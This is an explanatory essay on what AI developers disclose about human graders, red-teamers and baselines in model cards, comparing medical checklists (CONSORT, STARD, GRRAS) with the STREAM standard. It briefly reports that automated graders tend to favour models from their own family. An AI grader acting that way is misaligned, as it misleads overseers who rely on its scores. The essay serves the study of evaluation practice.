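# Reporting standards for human evaluation in AI model cards and safety claims

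## Human judgement behind the claims in a model card

A model card is a document that explains what an AI model is for, how testers examined it and what risks they found. Developers usually publish it when they release the model, and some call it a "system card" or a "model report". Many of the results depend on human judgement. People decided which answers count as correct, and for many of the tests people also read the model's answers and marked them safe or unsafe. Reporting standards for human evaluation set out what a developer should disclose about these people and their work, so that readers can decide how much to trust the results.

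### From two pages to two hundred

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference on fairness and accountability in January 2019, proposed that every released model come with a model card, a record of one to two pages. The card was meant to address errors such as commercial face recognition's failures on darker-skinned women, which people learned of only once the systems were in use. It had nine sections, including intended use, evaluation data and ethical considerations, and reported performance separately for groups defined by characteristics such as age and sex. Mitchell and colleagues compared it to TRIPOD, an existing statement in medicine on how to report prediction models.

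One of Mitchell and colleagues' two sample cards described a smile detector. Its error rates depend on the judgement of annotators who looked at photographs of celebrities and decided who was smiling and who looked young. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to disclose who such annotators were, what instructions and pay they received and how far they agreed, but in the dataset's documentation rather than in the model card. That was reasonable when the test was a public dataset with its own paper, but it works badly now that developers often report tests they built privately and documented thinly. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) criticise this habit in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which sets out a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. Mitchell and colleagues also conceded that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and they wanted outside audits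 alongside it.

The format spread quickly, and *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analyzed 32,000 model cards. The cards for the most capable models also grew longer. In *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) gathered 22 model and system cards and found that the system cards averaged about 30,700 words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, is over 200 pages long. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the assessment of the most dangerous capabilities starts on page 71, after chapters on jailbreaks, health advice, deception and other topics. Campsie and colleagues found the documents hard to compare because some developers fill them mostly with capability benchmarks, while others give far more space to safety tests and deployment decisions.

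Mitchell and colleagues mainly wanted model cards to help people choose a suitable model and avoid misusing it. Developers now also use them to justify a release. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI treats the models as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, then describes safeguards meant to "sufficiently minimize the associated risks". OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups its biological tests by the capability threshold each one informs.

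Sometimes a test changes the model before release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes 18 days of work by an outside biosecurity group, from first access on October 26 to a final report on November 13, four days before the public launch. SecureBio found that an early variant, with its external filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help in evading DNA screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. (Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout.)

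### What people do in an evaluation, and how it goes wrong

Before a model can be scored, someone has to write an answer key, which is the set of reference answers or the rubric that graders use to mark responses. Keys contain mistakes. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that scores on several biology benchmarks levelled off well below 100%, apparently in part because of errors in the benchmark data. A key can also be too strict, for instance by rejecting a correct answer in unexpected units, or so loose that a model can pass by guessing. In a test for dangerous capabilities, an overly strict key is more worrying because it can make a capable model look harmless.

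Competent graders can differ widely when they score open-ended responses. Anthropic recruited chemistry experts to probe Mythos 5.1 and rate how much it helped towards a catastrophic scenario, from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (insight comparable to a world-leading expert's). Two of them found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. If the first two scores were 3s, the average of the three is 2, a rating that none of them gave. Anthropic disclosed the split, which an average alone would have hidden.

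Having too few graders or giving them too little time also causes problems. The method for settling disagreements matters too, because a majority vote can overrule a dissenter who was right, and a single senior arbiter has a lot of influence over the final score.

Expert time is expensive, so developers often use an automated grader, a language model that scores another model's responses. People then mark a sample by hand to check the grader's accuracy. Automated graders have known biases, including a tendency to favour models from their own family. In its card for GPT-5.2, OpenAI reported that one version did worse than its predecessor at resisting known jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a model past its safety training). It investigated and attributed some of the errors to the grader. A disappointing score gives developers a reason to investigate, but they may never do so when a grader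 wrongly passes unsafe responses, because that error improves the score.

In red teaming, people try to make a model behave harmfully to find its weaknesses. Finding none is reassuring only if they were skilled and tried hard. Anthropic had some of its in-house science fellows attempt to design a dangerous agent with Mythos 5.1, and the fellows reported needing their own expertise to ask questions that drew out anything useful. Users who knew how to challenge the model also caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. Red-team results may therefore understate what more skilled attackers could extract and overstate what less skilled ones could.

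Besides specialists, Anthropic hires crowd workers through data platforms for safety evaluation and adversarial testing. The card's two-sentence section on them covers their tasks and Anthropic's standards for pay and working conditions.

Other people take the test themselves, and their score is the human baseline against which the model's score is compared. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* records that the model outscored every human expert on each of the group's knowledge benchmarks. How impressive that is depends on who the experts were and the conditions they worked under. McCaslin and colleagues point to claims of performance "above human average" in model reports that don't clearly identify the humans.

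Anthropic was more specific about a test in which models analyse and design RNA sequences. Its baseline came from 57 people at the leading edge of the US job market for machine learning in biology, with instructions to spend no more than two to three hours. Even so, some care is necessary. Anthropic noted that one Mythos 5.1 run beat the top human, but the model had eight runs. (Anthropic's formal thresholds use the model's mean, which is fairer.)

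Finally, people serve as participants in uplift trials, in which researchers compare how well people do a task with and without access to a model. The participants have to resemble the people the developer is worried about, since a trial on professional virologists provides little evidence about novices. The trial also needs a real comparison group. Anthropic reported a related exercise, not an uplift trial, in which five teams of biologists and language-model specialists used the model to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Seven of the nine participants who gave a rating thought the task impossible without the model. Their opinion is informative, but all five teams had the model, so nobody tested whether the task could be done without it.

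The same exercise shows how a result can depend on both graders and participants. The graders could not reliably tell the plant-disease specialists' plans from the generalists'. Anthropic and its partner concluded that the model had largely closed the gap in expertise. That may well be right, but graders would also struggle to tell the plans apart if the rubric were too coarse, and the exercise had only five teams.

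### An example: 94% of 200 responses

Suppose a model card makes a familiar kind of claim, that experts judged 94% of 200 high-risk responses safe. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, a model that refuses 94% of the harmful prompts in a public test. According to the paper, such claims typically omit the prompts, the instructions to raters and the reason for the chosen threshold.

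Taken at face value, the invented sentence means that 188 responses passed and 12 failed. A reader cannot tell:

- Who the experts were. They could be toxicologists or software engineers, and two people or twenty. They could work for the developer.
- What they knew. They may have known which company's model wrote the responses, or that a launch depended on the result. Nor is it clear what instructions they had, or what "safe" meant in them.
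- What the developer left out. The 200 could be all the responses collected or a selection from 2,000. Graders may have skipped the ones they could not judge, and refusals by the model may count as safe responses.
- Whether they agreed. Perhaps three people scored every response and nearly always matched. Perhaps each response had one reader.

The 12 failures are a mystery as well. They could be slightly careless remarks or working instructions for a poison.

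Two developers could truthfully report the same result, "94% of 200", from very different studies. In one, three outside toxicologists independently score all 200 responses without knowing which model wrote them, and they agree on almost every one. In the other, one employee with a chemistry degree scores the responses left after colleagues have removed the awkward cases.

### Good reporting and good evaluation

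McCaslin and colleagues state that their standard covers only how an evaluation is reported, not how good it is. A developer can comply fully while describing a badly flawed evaluation, as long as outsiders get enough information to see the flaws.

One of Anthropic's evaluations tests whether a model can design DNA fragments that evade the screening systems of gene-synthesis companies and still assemble into a virus. Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria for one of ten pathogens. Anthropic said it intends to retire the test and explained that the automatic scoring may reject some valid approaches and pass some designs that would never produce a working virus. The evaluation is weak, but Anthropic reported it well, because readers can see from these disclosures that the result deserves little weight.

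The invented sentence is the opposite case. The study behind it might be excellent, but nobody outside the company can find out. Good reporting can't make up for a bad test, but without it even a good test is of little use to anyone who doesn't already trust the developer. Developers also have a reason to withhold the details, since publishing them gives critics much more to attack than a one-line result does. That is one argument for a common checklist of the kind that medicine has long used and STREAM now offers for AI.

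### Test scores and safety claims

Even if the developer answers every question above well, the 94% is still only a test score. Vishwarupe and colleagues distinguish a descriptive statement, that a model achieved some percentage on a test, from a normative one, that the model is safe enough or its risks are adequately mitigated. They tell the two apart by how the number is used. Once someone relies on it to argue for a deployment decision, or to argue that a model falls below a danger threshold, that person is making a safety claim.

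Concluding that a model is safe because raters judged 94% of 200 responses safe requires further premises. Someone has to justify accepting 94% rather than requiring 99%. The 200 responses also have to resemble what the model will produce in use. If they do, a 6% failure rate over a million such requests would mean about 60,000 unsafe responses. Whether that is tolerable depends on how bad the failures are and what other safeguards would catch them, neither of which the percentage measures.

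A score and a safety claim can appear within a few lines of each other. In the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports a score showing that the model gave harmless responses to single harmful requests slightly less often than Claude Opus 5 did. It also makes a safety claim when it assesses the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. The score alone could neither establish nor refute that claim.

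Scores can conflict with claims, and human evidence matters most when they do. Anthropic had to decide whether Mythos 5.1 crossed a threshold it calls CB-2, meaning that the model could replace the experts whose scarcity now limits the development of new chemical and biological weapons. The model passed a mark for notable capability on both of the automated tests relevant to that threshold, and on the RNA test Anthropic judged that it matched top performers in the US labour market.

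Anthropic nevertheless concluded that the model does not cross CB-2. It considers the automated tests necessary but not sufficient, and it relied on reports from people who had worked with the model. They found that the model rarely produced a new idea, went along with weak plans and sometimes misrepresented the literature. No expert in the testing had rated any model as equal to a world-leading specialist. Most of these people had worked with an earlier variant without the usual safety training, and Anthropic suspects the weaknesses were somewhat more pronounced in that variant. It saw similar weaknesses in the final model and kept its conclusion, with modestly less confidence.

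## Reporting checklists in medicine and their counterparts for AI

Medical researchers faced the same problem decades earlier. Reports of randomised trials, in which chance decides who receives a treatment, often left out how the researchers had assigned patients or who judged whether the patients got better. CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), a list of what every trial report should contain, appeared in 1996 and was revised in 2001, 2010 and 2025. The statistician Douglas Altman, who worked on it for many years, said that readers "should not have to infer what was probably done."

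### Making and enforcing a checklist

Producing a reporting checklist takes a lot of work. For the latest version of CONSORT, Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 statement*, searched the literature for suggested changes and gathered evidence on what biases trials. They then ran a Delphi survey, in which participants rate proposals over several rounds. The first round had 317 respondents and the third had 290. The largest group was the 198 statisticians, methodologists and epidemiologists, and 17 participants represented patients. Thirty invited experts discussed the results over two days in March 2023, and a smaller group settled the wording in Oxford the next month. The final version, which has 30 items and a diagram for tracking participants through a trial, was published in April 2025. That was more than five years after CONSORT's organisers agreed to work on the update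 with the group behind a sister guideline for trial protocols.

*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (2025), a much longer document published alongside the list, gives the reasoning and evidence behind each item and a real example of good reporting. For instance, authors who are unsure how much detail to give on hiding treatment assignments can read about a trial in which researchers lined the envelopes with aluminium foil so that nobody could read the assignments against a bright light.

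Medical journals do most of the enforcement of reporting checklists. *Update on the endorsement of CONSORT by high impact factor journals* reports that more than 600 journals endorse CONSORT. Endorsement may mean only that a journal recommends CONSORT in its instructions to authors. Dozens of journals also require authors to submit a completed checklist with the manuscript, according to *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported in published papers*. Authors typically write beside each item where the paper addresses it. The EQUATOR Network, which maintains a library of reporting guidelines, advises authors to publish the completed checklist as a supplement so that readers can find information and see how the authors interpreted the guidance.

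Registration is a separate check that helps outsiders spot changes to a trial that its authors didn't report. Since 2005 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has made registration before the first patient enrols a condition of publication. Authors who follow CONSORT give the registry's name, the trial's number and the registration date, say where to find the protocol, and report important changes made after the trial began. Hopewell and colleagues cite evidence that published outcomes often differ from the registered ones, frequently in favour of statistically significant results.

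### What the guidelines require about human judges

In a medical trial, the people most like human graders in an AI evaluation are the outcome assessors, who decide whether a patient has experienced the result under study. Blinding them means keeping them from knowing which treatment the patient received. Under CONSORT, authors state who was blind to the treatment (participants, care providers, outcome assessors, data analysts) and how the trial achieved this. Hopewell and colleagues want authors to stop using the phrase "double blind" without defining it. A survey of authors from 200 trials described as double blind found 18 different combinations of people who had been blind.

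Someone in a trial also has to judge harms, much as a grader marks an AI response safe or unsafe. A checklist item added in 2025 covers how the researchers defined and assessed harms, and the explanation document adds who assessed them and whether the assessors knew which treatment each participant received. This guidance was needed because 89% of 184 drug trials published in four leading journals in 2015 and 2016 did not report who decided whether the drug had caused a harm.

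CONSORT has much less on the competence of judges. It covers the qualifications of people who deliver a treatment, and one of its examples is a trial that accepted only operators who had done at least 30 aneurysm procedures. No item on the main list covers outcome assessors' qualifications or how often two assessors would agree. CONSORT covers missing judgements better, since authors are expected to report how they handled missing data, how many participants they lost or excluded and why, and how many they included in each analysis.

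Studies of diagnostic tests come closer to AI grading. STARD (Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy), last revised in 2015, covers studies that compare a test, such as a scan, with a reference standard, the best available way to establish whether the patient has the disease. The reference standard is often an expert's opinion. Under STARD, authors report whether the people reading the scan knew the reference result, and whether the people who determined the reference result had seen the scan. They also report how they handled indeterminate results. A radiologist who can't tell is much like a grader who picks "cannot judge", and dropping such cases can make a test look more accurate than it is.

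When a developer checks an automated grader against human experts, the study has the same structure as a diagnostic accuracy study, with the experts as the reference standard. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended STARD to AI-based tests after a literature review and an international survey of experts. Its additions mostly concern the data and the AI system, so most of the guidance on reporting human readers still comes from the older STARD items.

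CONSORT and STARD cover agreement between judges in little detail. GRRAS (Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies), a 15-item list from 2011, focuses almost entirely on it. Under GRRAS, authors report the number of raters, how they were selected, their training and experience, what information they could see, and whether they worked independently. Authors also report how closely the ratings matched, with a measure of statistical uncertainty. A developer could follow GRRAS almost item by item to describe a panel of safety graders.

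Three newer guidelines deal with AI directly. Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020), in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, wrote CONSORT-AI for trials in which the treatment involves an AI system. It adds 11 items to the original CONSORT list, according to *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials*. Of the people involved in a trial, it mainly covers the AI system's users, and it requires authors to describe the expertise those users need.

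*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) extends TRIPOD, the statement on prediction models that Mitchell and colleagues cited as a precedent for model cards. It has 19 main items and 50 subitems, of which 14 items and 32 subitems apply to every kind of study. It covers human judges in more detail than CONSORT does. If people labelled the data, authors report how many there were, their background, how much of the data more than one person labelled, and how well they agreed. If the outcome depends on subjective interpretation, authors also describe the assessors' qualifications and instructions.

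The Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool, or CHART, is for studies of health advice from chatbots. Typically, researchers ask several chatbots the same questions and experts grade the answers, which makes this the medical design most like the invented "94% of 200" example. Under CHART, authors identify the model, explain how they developed the prompts, describe the reference standard, archive the responses and report potentially harmful ones, according to a summary in *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots*. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses*, a study of advice on vegetarian and vegan diets, follows CHART and provides the completed checklist, which covers how the researchers evaluated the answers and chose the sample size.

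### Evidence on what checklists change

The largest body of evidence comes from a review for Cochrane, an international network that produces systematic reviews of medical research. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) summarises the review, which collected 50 earlier evaluations covering 16,604 trials. One of the main comparisons was between journals that endorse CONSORT and journals that don't. Reporting was more complete in the endorsing journals on 25 of 27 outcomes, which were the 22 items of the 2001 checklist, four finer points about blinding and a total score.

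*The influence of CONSORT on the quality of reporting* gives more detail, apparently from an earlier count of the same evidence (16,222 trials). Only 7 of the 25 differences were statistically significant. The largest was for allocation concealment, which means keeping the person who enrolls patients from knowing which treatment comes next. Trials in endorsing journals were 81% more likely to report it (95% confidence interval 37% to 140%).

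It's hard to know how much of this is due to CONSORT. Journals weren't randomly assigned to endorse it, and those that did may also have had stricter editors or more statisticians among their reviewers. Hopewell and colleagues accept that a causal effect cannot be proven. The agreement among so many outcomes is somewhat reassuring, but all 27 come from the same journals and trials, so they are far from independent.

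The gains also started from a low base. If 10% of reports described allocation concealment, an 81% relative improvement would bring that to about 18%. An evaluation of more than 176,000 trials, cited by Hopewell and colleagues, found that the share rose from 5.1% in 1966–1990 to 19.3% in 2010–2018. In a review of 622 anaesthesiology trials in prominent journals, the share that stated the blinding status of participants, care providers and data collectors rose from 10% to 26%. So after more than two decades of CONSORT, and with support from hundreds of journals, large gaps remained in the reporting of well-known items.

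There is less evidence on the AI guidelines. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* used TRIPOD-LLM to assess 23 studies. Most described their background and aims adequately, but they often left out details of the data and prompts and seldom shared code. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* covers eight studies, one of which cited TRIPOD-LLM. Five of the eight published only parts of their prompts, and three published none. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* concluded that reporting in radiology was insufficient.

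These reviews measure how far studies fall short of a guideline, but not whether the guideline helps. Measuring that would require a comparison with similar studies whose authors had no such guideline. Some of the studies may also have been under way before TRIPOD-LLM was published in January 2025.

Even where reporting clearly improved, the trials themselves may not have. CONSORT, like STREAM, covers only reporting, and Hopewell and colleagues warn against using it to assess quality. Poor reporting can also hide good work. Researchers who inspected trial protocols found that some trials had properly concealed allocation even though their reports never mentioned it.

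Reporting and quality are related, though. Trials with inadequate or unclear allocation concealment tend to find larger treatment effects, which suggests that missing details in a report are at least a warning sign. A checklist might also improve the next study, because researchers have a reason to blind assessors if they know they will have to report whether the assessors knew which patients had the drug. This seems plausible to both critics and supporters of checklists, but the Cochrane review can't settle it because it measured the completeness of reports.

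### STREAM

STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025 for chemical and biological tests, is the closest thing to CONSORT for model cards. It grew out of a checklist for analysing reports of such tests, which one of them, Luca Righetti, had written the year before. The three lead authors separately built on that checklist, using shortcomings they had noticed in recent model reports, and then merged their drafts. The team then sought comments from 23 outside experts in government, civil society, academia and AI companies who knew about transparency standards, the design of chemical and biological tests, or research on misuse. Towards the end, five people scored two model reports with a near-final version, and the team clarified wording that had caused trouble.

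This process was much lighter than CONSORT's, with no survey rounds or consensus meeting. The team consulted some people familiar with testing at the large AI companies, among others, and adapted or removed criteria that they or other experts flagged as sensitive. Consulting the people who will have to comply is normal (73 trial investigators took part in the CONSORT survey), and it probably makes companies more likely to use the standard. It also gives companies some influence over what they will have to disclose.

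McCaslin and colleagues set four goals before drafting their standard: developers shouldn't be able to satisfy it with empty phrases, it should add little work, it shouldn't require disclosing hazardous information, and different assessors should apply it in much the same way. To prevent empty phrases, they replaced broad prompts about how a test was developed with specific questions, such as whether anyone had independently reviewed the answer key.

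They also decided to count only information in the model report itself. If only the paper behind a benchmark describes the human baseline, the developer gets no credit for it. This is a change from Mitchell and colleagues, who accepted leaving details about annotators in a dataset's own documentation.

The 28 criteria fall into six groups:

- Threat relevance (3 criteria): the danger the test bears on, the scores that would count as evidence for or against a dangerous capability, and a sample question with an answer.
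- Test construction, grading and scoring (9): the number and format of the questions, how the answer key came about, and three criteria each for human and automated graders.
- Model elicitation (3): the version tested, the safeguards in force, and what testers did to get the model's best performance.
- Model performance (3): the scores, their uncertainty, and results under other test conditions.
- Baseline performance (5): three criteria for a human baseline, or two for explaining its absence and offering another comparison.
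- Results interpretation (5): the conclusion about risk, what would have changed it, how performance might soon improve, how long staff had to consider the results before release, and any disagreements.

A test with human graders and a human baseline has to meet only 23 of these 28 items, because the other five are for tests with automated graders or no human baseline.

Each criterion has a minimum level, worth half a point, and a full-credit level, worth one point. To earn the full point, a developer must report everything in the minimum and all or most of the extra details. A developer that omits any part of the minimum scores zero on that criterion, even if it gives extra details. For example, a developer scores zero if it reports how many graders it used and how it found them, but not where they work. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if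 it fully satisfies every criterion, and they kept the half point to recognise honest but incomplete efforts. Assessors have since applied the standard to real model reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), for example, applies it to three from spring 2025.

One criterion requires a developer to state whether it registered in advance what results would have changed its conclusion. "No" is an acceptable answer.

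### The criteria for human graders

To meet the minimum standard for the grader sample, a developer must report the graders' specific qualifications, such as a doctorate in microbiology, and their institutional affiliation. Full credit also requires the number of graders, how the developer recruited them and any training they had. McCaslin and colleagues give a model answer for each criterion, as CONSORT does. The one for this criterion describes five microbiologists from an expert network who received two hours of training and had no ongoing conflicts of interest.

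The number of graders is required only for full credit, while the minimum level already requires the number of people who set a human baseline and the number of experts who check an automated grader. This difference is odd, because a panel of one or two graders is at least as worrying as a small baseline group.

A developer must at least outline the grading instructions or rubric and state whether grading was blind. Full credit requires the number of independent graders per item and the method for settling disagreements. In the model answer, three graders score each answer in random order, without knowing whether a person or a model wrote it, and spend about eight minutes per question. When their scores differ, as they do on 23% of the questions, the graders discuss the question for 15 minutes and either reach consensus or exclude it, which removes 7% of the responses. The criterion doesn't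 specifically require this last figure, although it is among the most useful in the example because the excluded responses could easily be the alarming ones.

A statement that the graders largely agreed meets the minimum for reporting agreement. Full credit requires a suitable statistic, such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement two graders would reach by chance. If no statistic fits, perhaps because there are too few questions, the developer can explain that and describe the disagreements. The example answer reports 0.81 on a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, and adds that graders agreed most on factual recall and least on the risks of a proposed procedure. The weaker agreement on risks may matter more for a safety claim than the 0.81, because the graders are there to judge risk.

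STREAM is meant for capability tests, but these criteria carry over easily to the invented claim about 200 responses. Suppose the developer rewrote it to meet the minimum on all three:

> Toxicologists with doctorates, all employed by us, judged 94% of 200 high-risk responses safe. They marked a response unsafe if it contained a usable step towards making a poison. They knew which model had written the responses. Agreement between graders was high.

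This would earn 1.5 points out of 3 and is much better than the original. Readers now know that the graders worked for the company and knew they were grading its model. Full credit would also require the number of toxicologists and how many of them read each response. Even then, the developer would not have to disclose that the graders had skipped the 30 hardest responses before the 200 were counted.

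| Subject | Medical guidelines | STREAM | What STREAM lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifications | GRRAS: raters' training and experience. TRIPOD-LLM: background of annotators and assessors. CONSORT: only for people who deliver a treatment. | Qualifications and affiliation (minimum); number, recruitment and any training (full credit) | The number of graders at the minimum level; conflicts of interest beyond affiliation |
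| Blinding | CONSORT: who was blind, and how. STARD: what the people reading the test and the reference standard knew. | Whether grading was blind (minimum) | What the graders didn't know, and how the developer kept it from them |
| Abstention | STARD: handling of indeterminate results. CONSORT: missing data, exclusions with reasons, numbers analysed. | No criterion for graders who decline to score; related ones cover ambiguous questions and refusals by the model | How many responses graders skipped, why, and whether the percentage includes them |
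| Agreement | GRRAS: estimates with their statistical uncertainty. TRIPOD-LLM: agreement, and the share of data with more than one annotator. | A statement about agreement (minimum); a statistic or an explanation (full credit) | The uncertainty of the statistic |

The gap on abstention is the most serious of these, because a developer could get full marks on all three grading criteria while reporting a percentage that excludes every response the graders found too hard to judge.

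### Limits of the medical analogy

The comparison with medicine works best for grading. A doctor deciding whether a drug harmed a patient and a toxicologist deciding whether an AI model's response is dangerous both make judgement calls, and hoping for a particular result can sway either of them. Most of what GRRAS and STARD require would make sense in a model card with only the terms changed, but the institutions around the two kinds of report are much less alike.

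Researchers who run a trial usually need a journal to publish it, and the journal can send the paper back, whereas AI developers publish their own model cards. As McCaslin and colleagues point out, several companies have promised in their safety policies to publish key results, but no editor checks whether they have done it well. CONSORT's measured gains were modest even though hundreds of journals backed it, so a voluntary checklist without a gatekeeper will probably achieve less.

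AI does have some institutions that can enforce reporting standards. McCaslin and colleagues describe a reproducibility checklist backed by the 2019 NeurIPS conference as perhaps the most successful reporting standard in machine learning. Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS to use the same power over safety claims. That could help with research papers, but a conference can't enforce standards for model cards that aren't submitted to it.

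Governments could fill the role, though the guidance they have drafted so far is mostly advice. NIST, the US standards institute, has drafted a document on describing models and datasets, intended to inform voluntary standards. A second NIST draft, open for comment until 31 March 2026, sets out practices for language model evaluations but covers only automated benchmarks, so it offers little guidance on human grading. In Canada, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* advises evaluators to state an evaluation's purpose and document their methods openly.

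AI evaluation also has no equivalent of a trial registry. Under STREAM, a developer states whether it set its danger thresholds before or after running the test, but readers usually have to take its word for that unless it published its plan in advance or gave it to a credible outside party, which is the kind of registration McCaslin and colleagues have in mind.

Models also change faster than drugs. A drug is the same molecule in the trial and in the pharmacy, while a model can change between the test and the release, as it did during SecureBio's 18 days with GPT-6.2 Astra. Companies can also put a different model behind the same chatbot's name, which makes research on chatbots harder. This is why STREAM has a criterion on which version testers used and how it differs from the released one. Another criterion covers how performance might improve in the next three to six months. This would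 make no sense for a drug, but a model's performance can improve as users find better ways to prompt it.

A consensus process like CONSORT's would struggle to keep up with AI evaluation. CONSORT's latest revision took five years and replaced a 15-year-old version. McCaslin and colleagues call their standard version 1 and expect to update it as the science of evaluation matures. This is more realistic, though frequent revisions would make it harder to compare scores over time.

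A release schedule measured in weeks may justify skipping a careful study with dozens of graders, but it is a much weaker excuse for poor reporting. McCaslin and colleagues found that a few sentences are enough for many of their criteria, and they supply a fill-in-the-blank template. Writing that two employees graded the responses, that they knew which model it was and that each response had one reader takes about a minute, although being willing to publish it is harder.

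Developers have a better excuse for withholding details that would be dangerous to publish. Publishing the full methods of a blood-pressure trial is safe, but the questions and rubric from a test of bioweapons knowledge could help someone build a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues therefore let a developer withhold hazardous details if it shares them with an independent party that confirms this in the model report. Little of what the grading criteria require is hazardous. The number of graders, their qualifications and how often they agreed would not help someone make a pathogen.

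## Describing the evaluators: qualifications, recruitment and independence

The invented claim that experts judged 94% of 200 high-risk responses safe depends heavily on who the experts were, but the word "experts" tells readers very little about them. Suppose one response explains how to make a toxic gas. A hospital doctor might know what the gas does to people but have no idea whether the recipe would work. A chemist who develops paints might see that the recipe works but not know how little of the gas is lethal. Either expert could mark the response safe in good faith.

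The word also covers everyone from a first-year doctoral student to a professor, whether or not anyone checked their qualifications. A short description of the evaluators can clarify all of this, and each detail helps readers spot a different kind of error.

| What to disclose | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Number of evaluators, in total and per response | A result that depends on one person's habits or mistakes |
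| Field, level of qualification and practical experience | Graders who don't know enough to recognise a dangerous response |
| How the developer verified the qualifications | False or inflated credentials |
| Recruitment, including how many people the developer approached | A panel of acquaintances, or of people likely to be lenient |
| Training and practice | Graders who each had their own idea of "safe", or whom the developer coached towards one verdict |
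| Pay, and whether it was per hour or per response | Rushed work, or a rate too low to attract the specialists described |
| Time per response | Skimming |
| Employer, financial interests and past work for the developer | A stake in the result |

Some of these details are most useful together. If three graders each read all 200 responses in a four-hour afternoon, they averaged 72 seconds per response, which is too little time to check a page of chemistry. A fixed fee per response would explain why they hurried. Developers should also say whether graders could use a chatbot, because if they could, the "expert judgement" may have come partly from another model.

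Evaluators who don't work for the developer can also have conflicts of interest. An outside consultant who hopes for another contract has a stake in the result, and a biosecurity specialist whose organisation campaigns for stricter rules may be biased towards finding risks. In-house graders are sometimes the best people available, especially for material too sensitive to send outside. Readers can allow for a possible bias only if they know about it.

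### The Human Evaluation Datasheet

Researchers in natural language processing can record details about evaluators in the Human Evaluation Datasheet, a form introduced in 2021. *HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2025) presents its third version. Researchers have used the datasheet extensively in projects that repeat earlier human evaluations to see whether the results hold up. Belz and Thomson write that papers in the field commonly report only the number of evaluators, the qualities they rated and tables of average scores, even when major conclusions depend on those scores.

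In version 2.0, a single question covered what kind of evaluators took part, with further details in a text box. Version 3.0 has four questions instead:

- Are the evaluators experts in the subject?
- Did they receive payment, in money or in some other form such as course credits?
- Did the researchers already know any of them?
- Were any of the researchers themselves among the evaluators?

Splitting the question into four makes omissions easier to notice. Under the old question, "doctoral students in linguistics" could seem like a complete answer even if the students were unpaid members of the researchers' own lab. Now the researchers have to either disclose this or leave a field blank, which the online version flags as an error.

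The complete form, released earlier by Belz and Thomson (2024), also covers recruitment, training, time limits, quality checks and ethics committee approval. Ideally, researchers fill it in before the experiment as part of a public registration and update it afterwards only where necessary. In *SPHERE*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2025) likewise made "Who is participating in the evaluation?" one of five headings on an evaluation card, which they used to review 39 systems that combine people and AI.

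HEDS would improve most model cards, but it has gaps when the evaluation supports a safety claim. The question on expertise takes a yes or no, so readers would learn no more from a "yes" than from the word "experts". The form mentions degrees only as an example under "other characteristics". The payment question covers whether evaluators received anything, but not how much, and there is no question about employers or financial interests. The questions on acquaintances and authors suit a university, where the likely bias is a colleague doing a favour, but salaries and shares matter more in a company.

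### Ninety-two "domain experts"

*M2-Verify* (Ansari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of more than 469,000 claims about figures in scientific papers, built to test whether models can tell if a figure and its caption support a claim. Language models extracted the claims and altered some to make them false, so the team needed people to check a sample. According to the main text, 92 "verified domain experts" did this.

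Ansari and colleagues describe their evaluators in an appendix. They recruited the evaluators on Prolific, a platform where people take part in online studies for pay. All the evaluators lived in the United States. Those who assessed medical claims needed a graduate degree in medicine, nursing or health sciences, and the others needed one in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. The evaluators earned about $14 an hour and had an average of about 2,500 approved submissions on the platform.

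Ansari and colleagues used Prolific's screening filters to select for degrees, but they don't explain how anyone checked those degrees. Such filters usually rely on self-reported information, and participants have a reason to claim a degree if it gets them paid work. The 2,500 submissions suggest that participants were dependable online workers, but are little evidence that they could read medical scans.

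Even if every degree was genuine, the filter was broad. One of the sample claims is that two CT scans, taken eight months apart, show stable disease after a single dose of chemotherapy. Radiologists routinely make such comparisons, but probably few of them took part at $14 an hour, and someone with a master's degree in public health could also have passed the filter. In the general science half, a civil engineer could have judged a claim about quantum physics.

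This makes one of the main results hard to interpret. Two evaluators independently judged each of 200 claims without seeing the correct label, and they agreed on 79.6% of the general science claims but only 65.4% of the medical ones. Ansari and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the complexity and subjectivity of medical images. They may be right, but evaluators who lacked the right training would produce the same pattern. In that case, specialists might agree almost every time. If the images are truly ambiguous, better-qualified evaluators won't help much and some of the labels are open to dispute.

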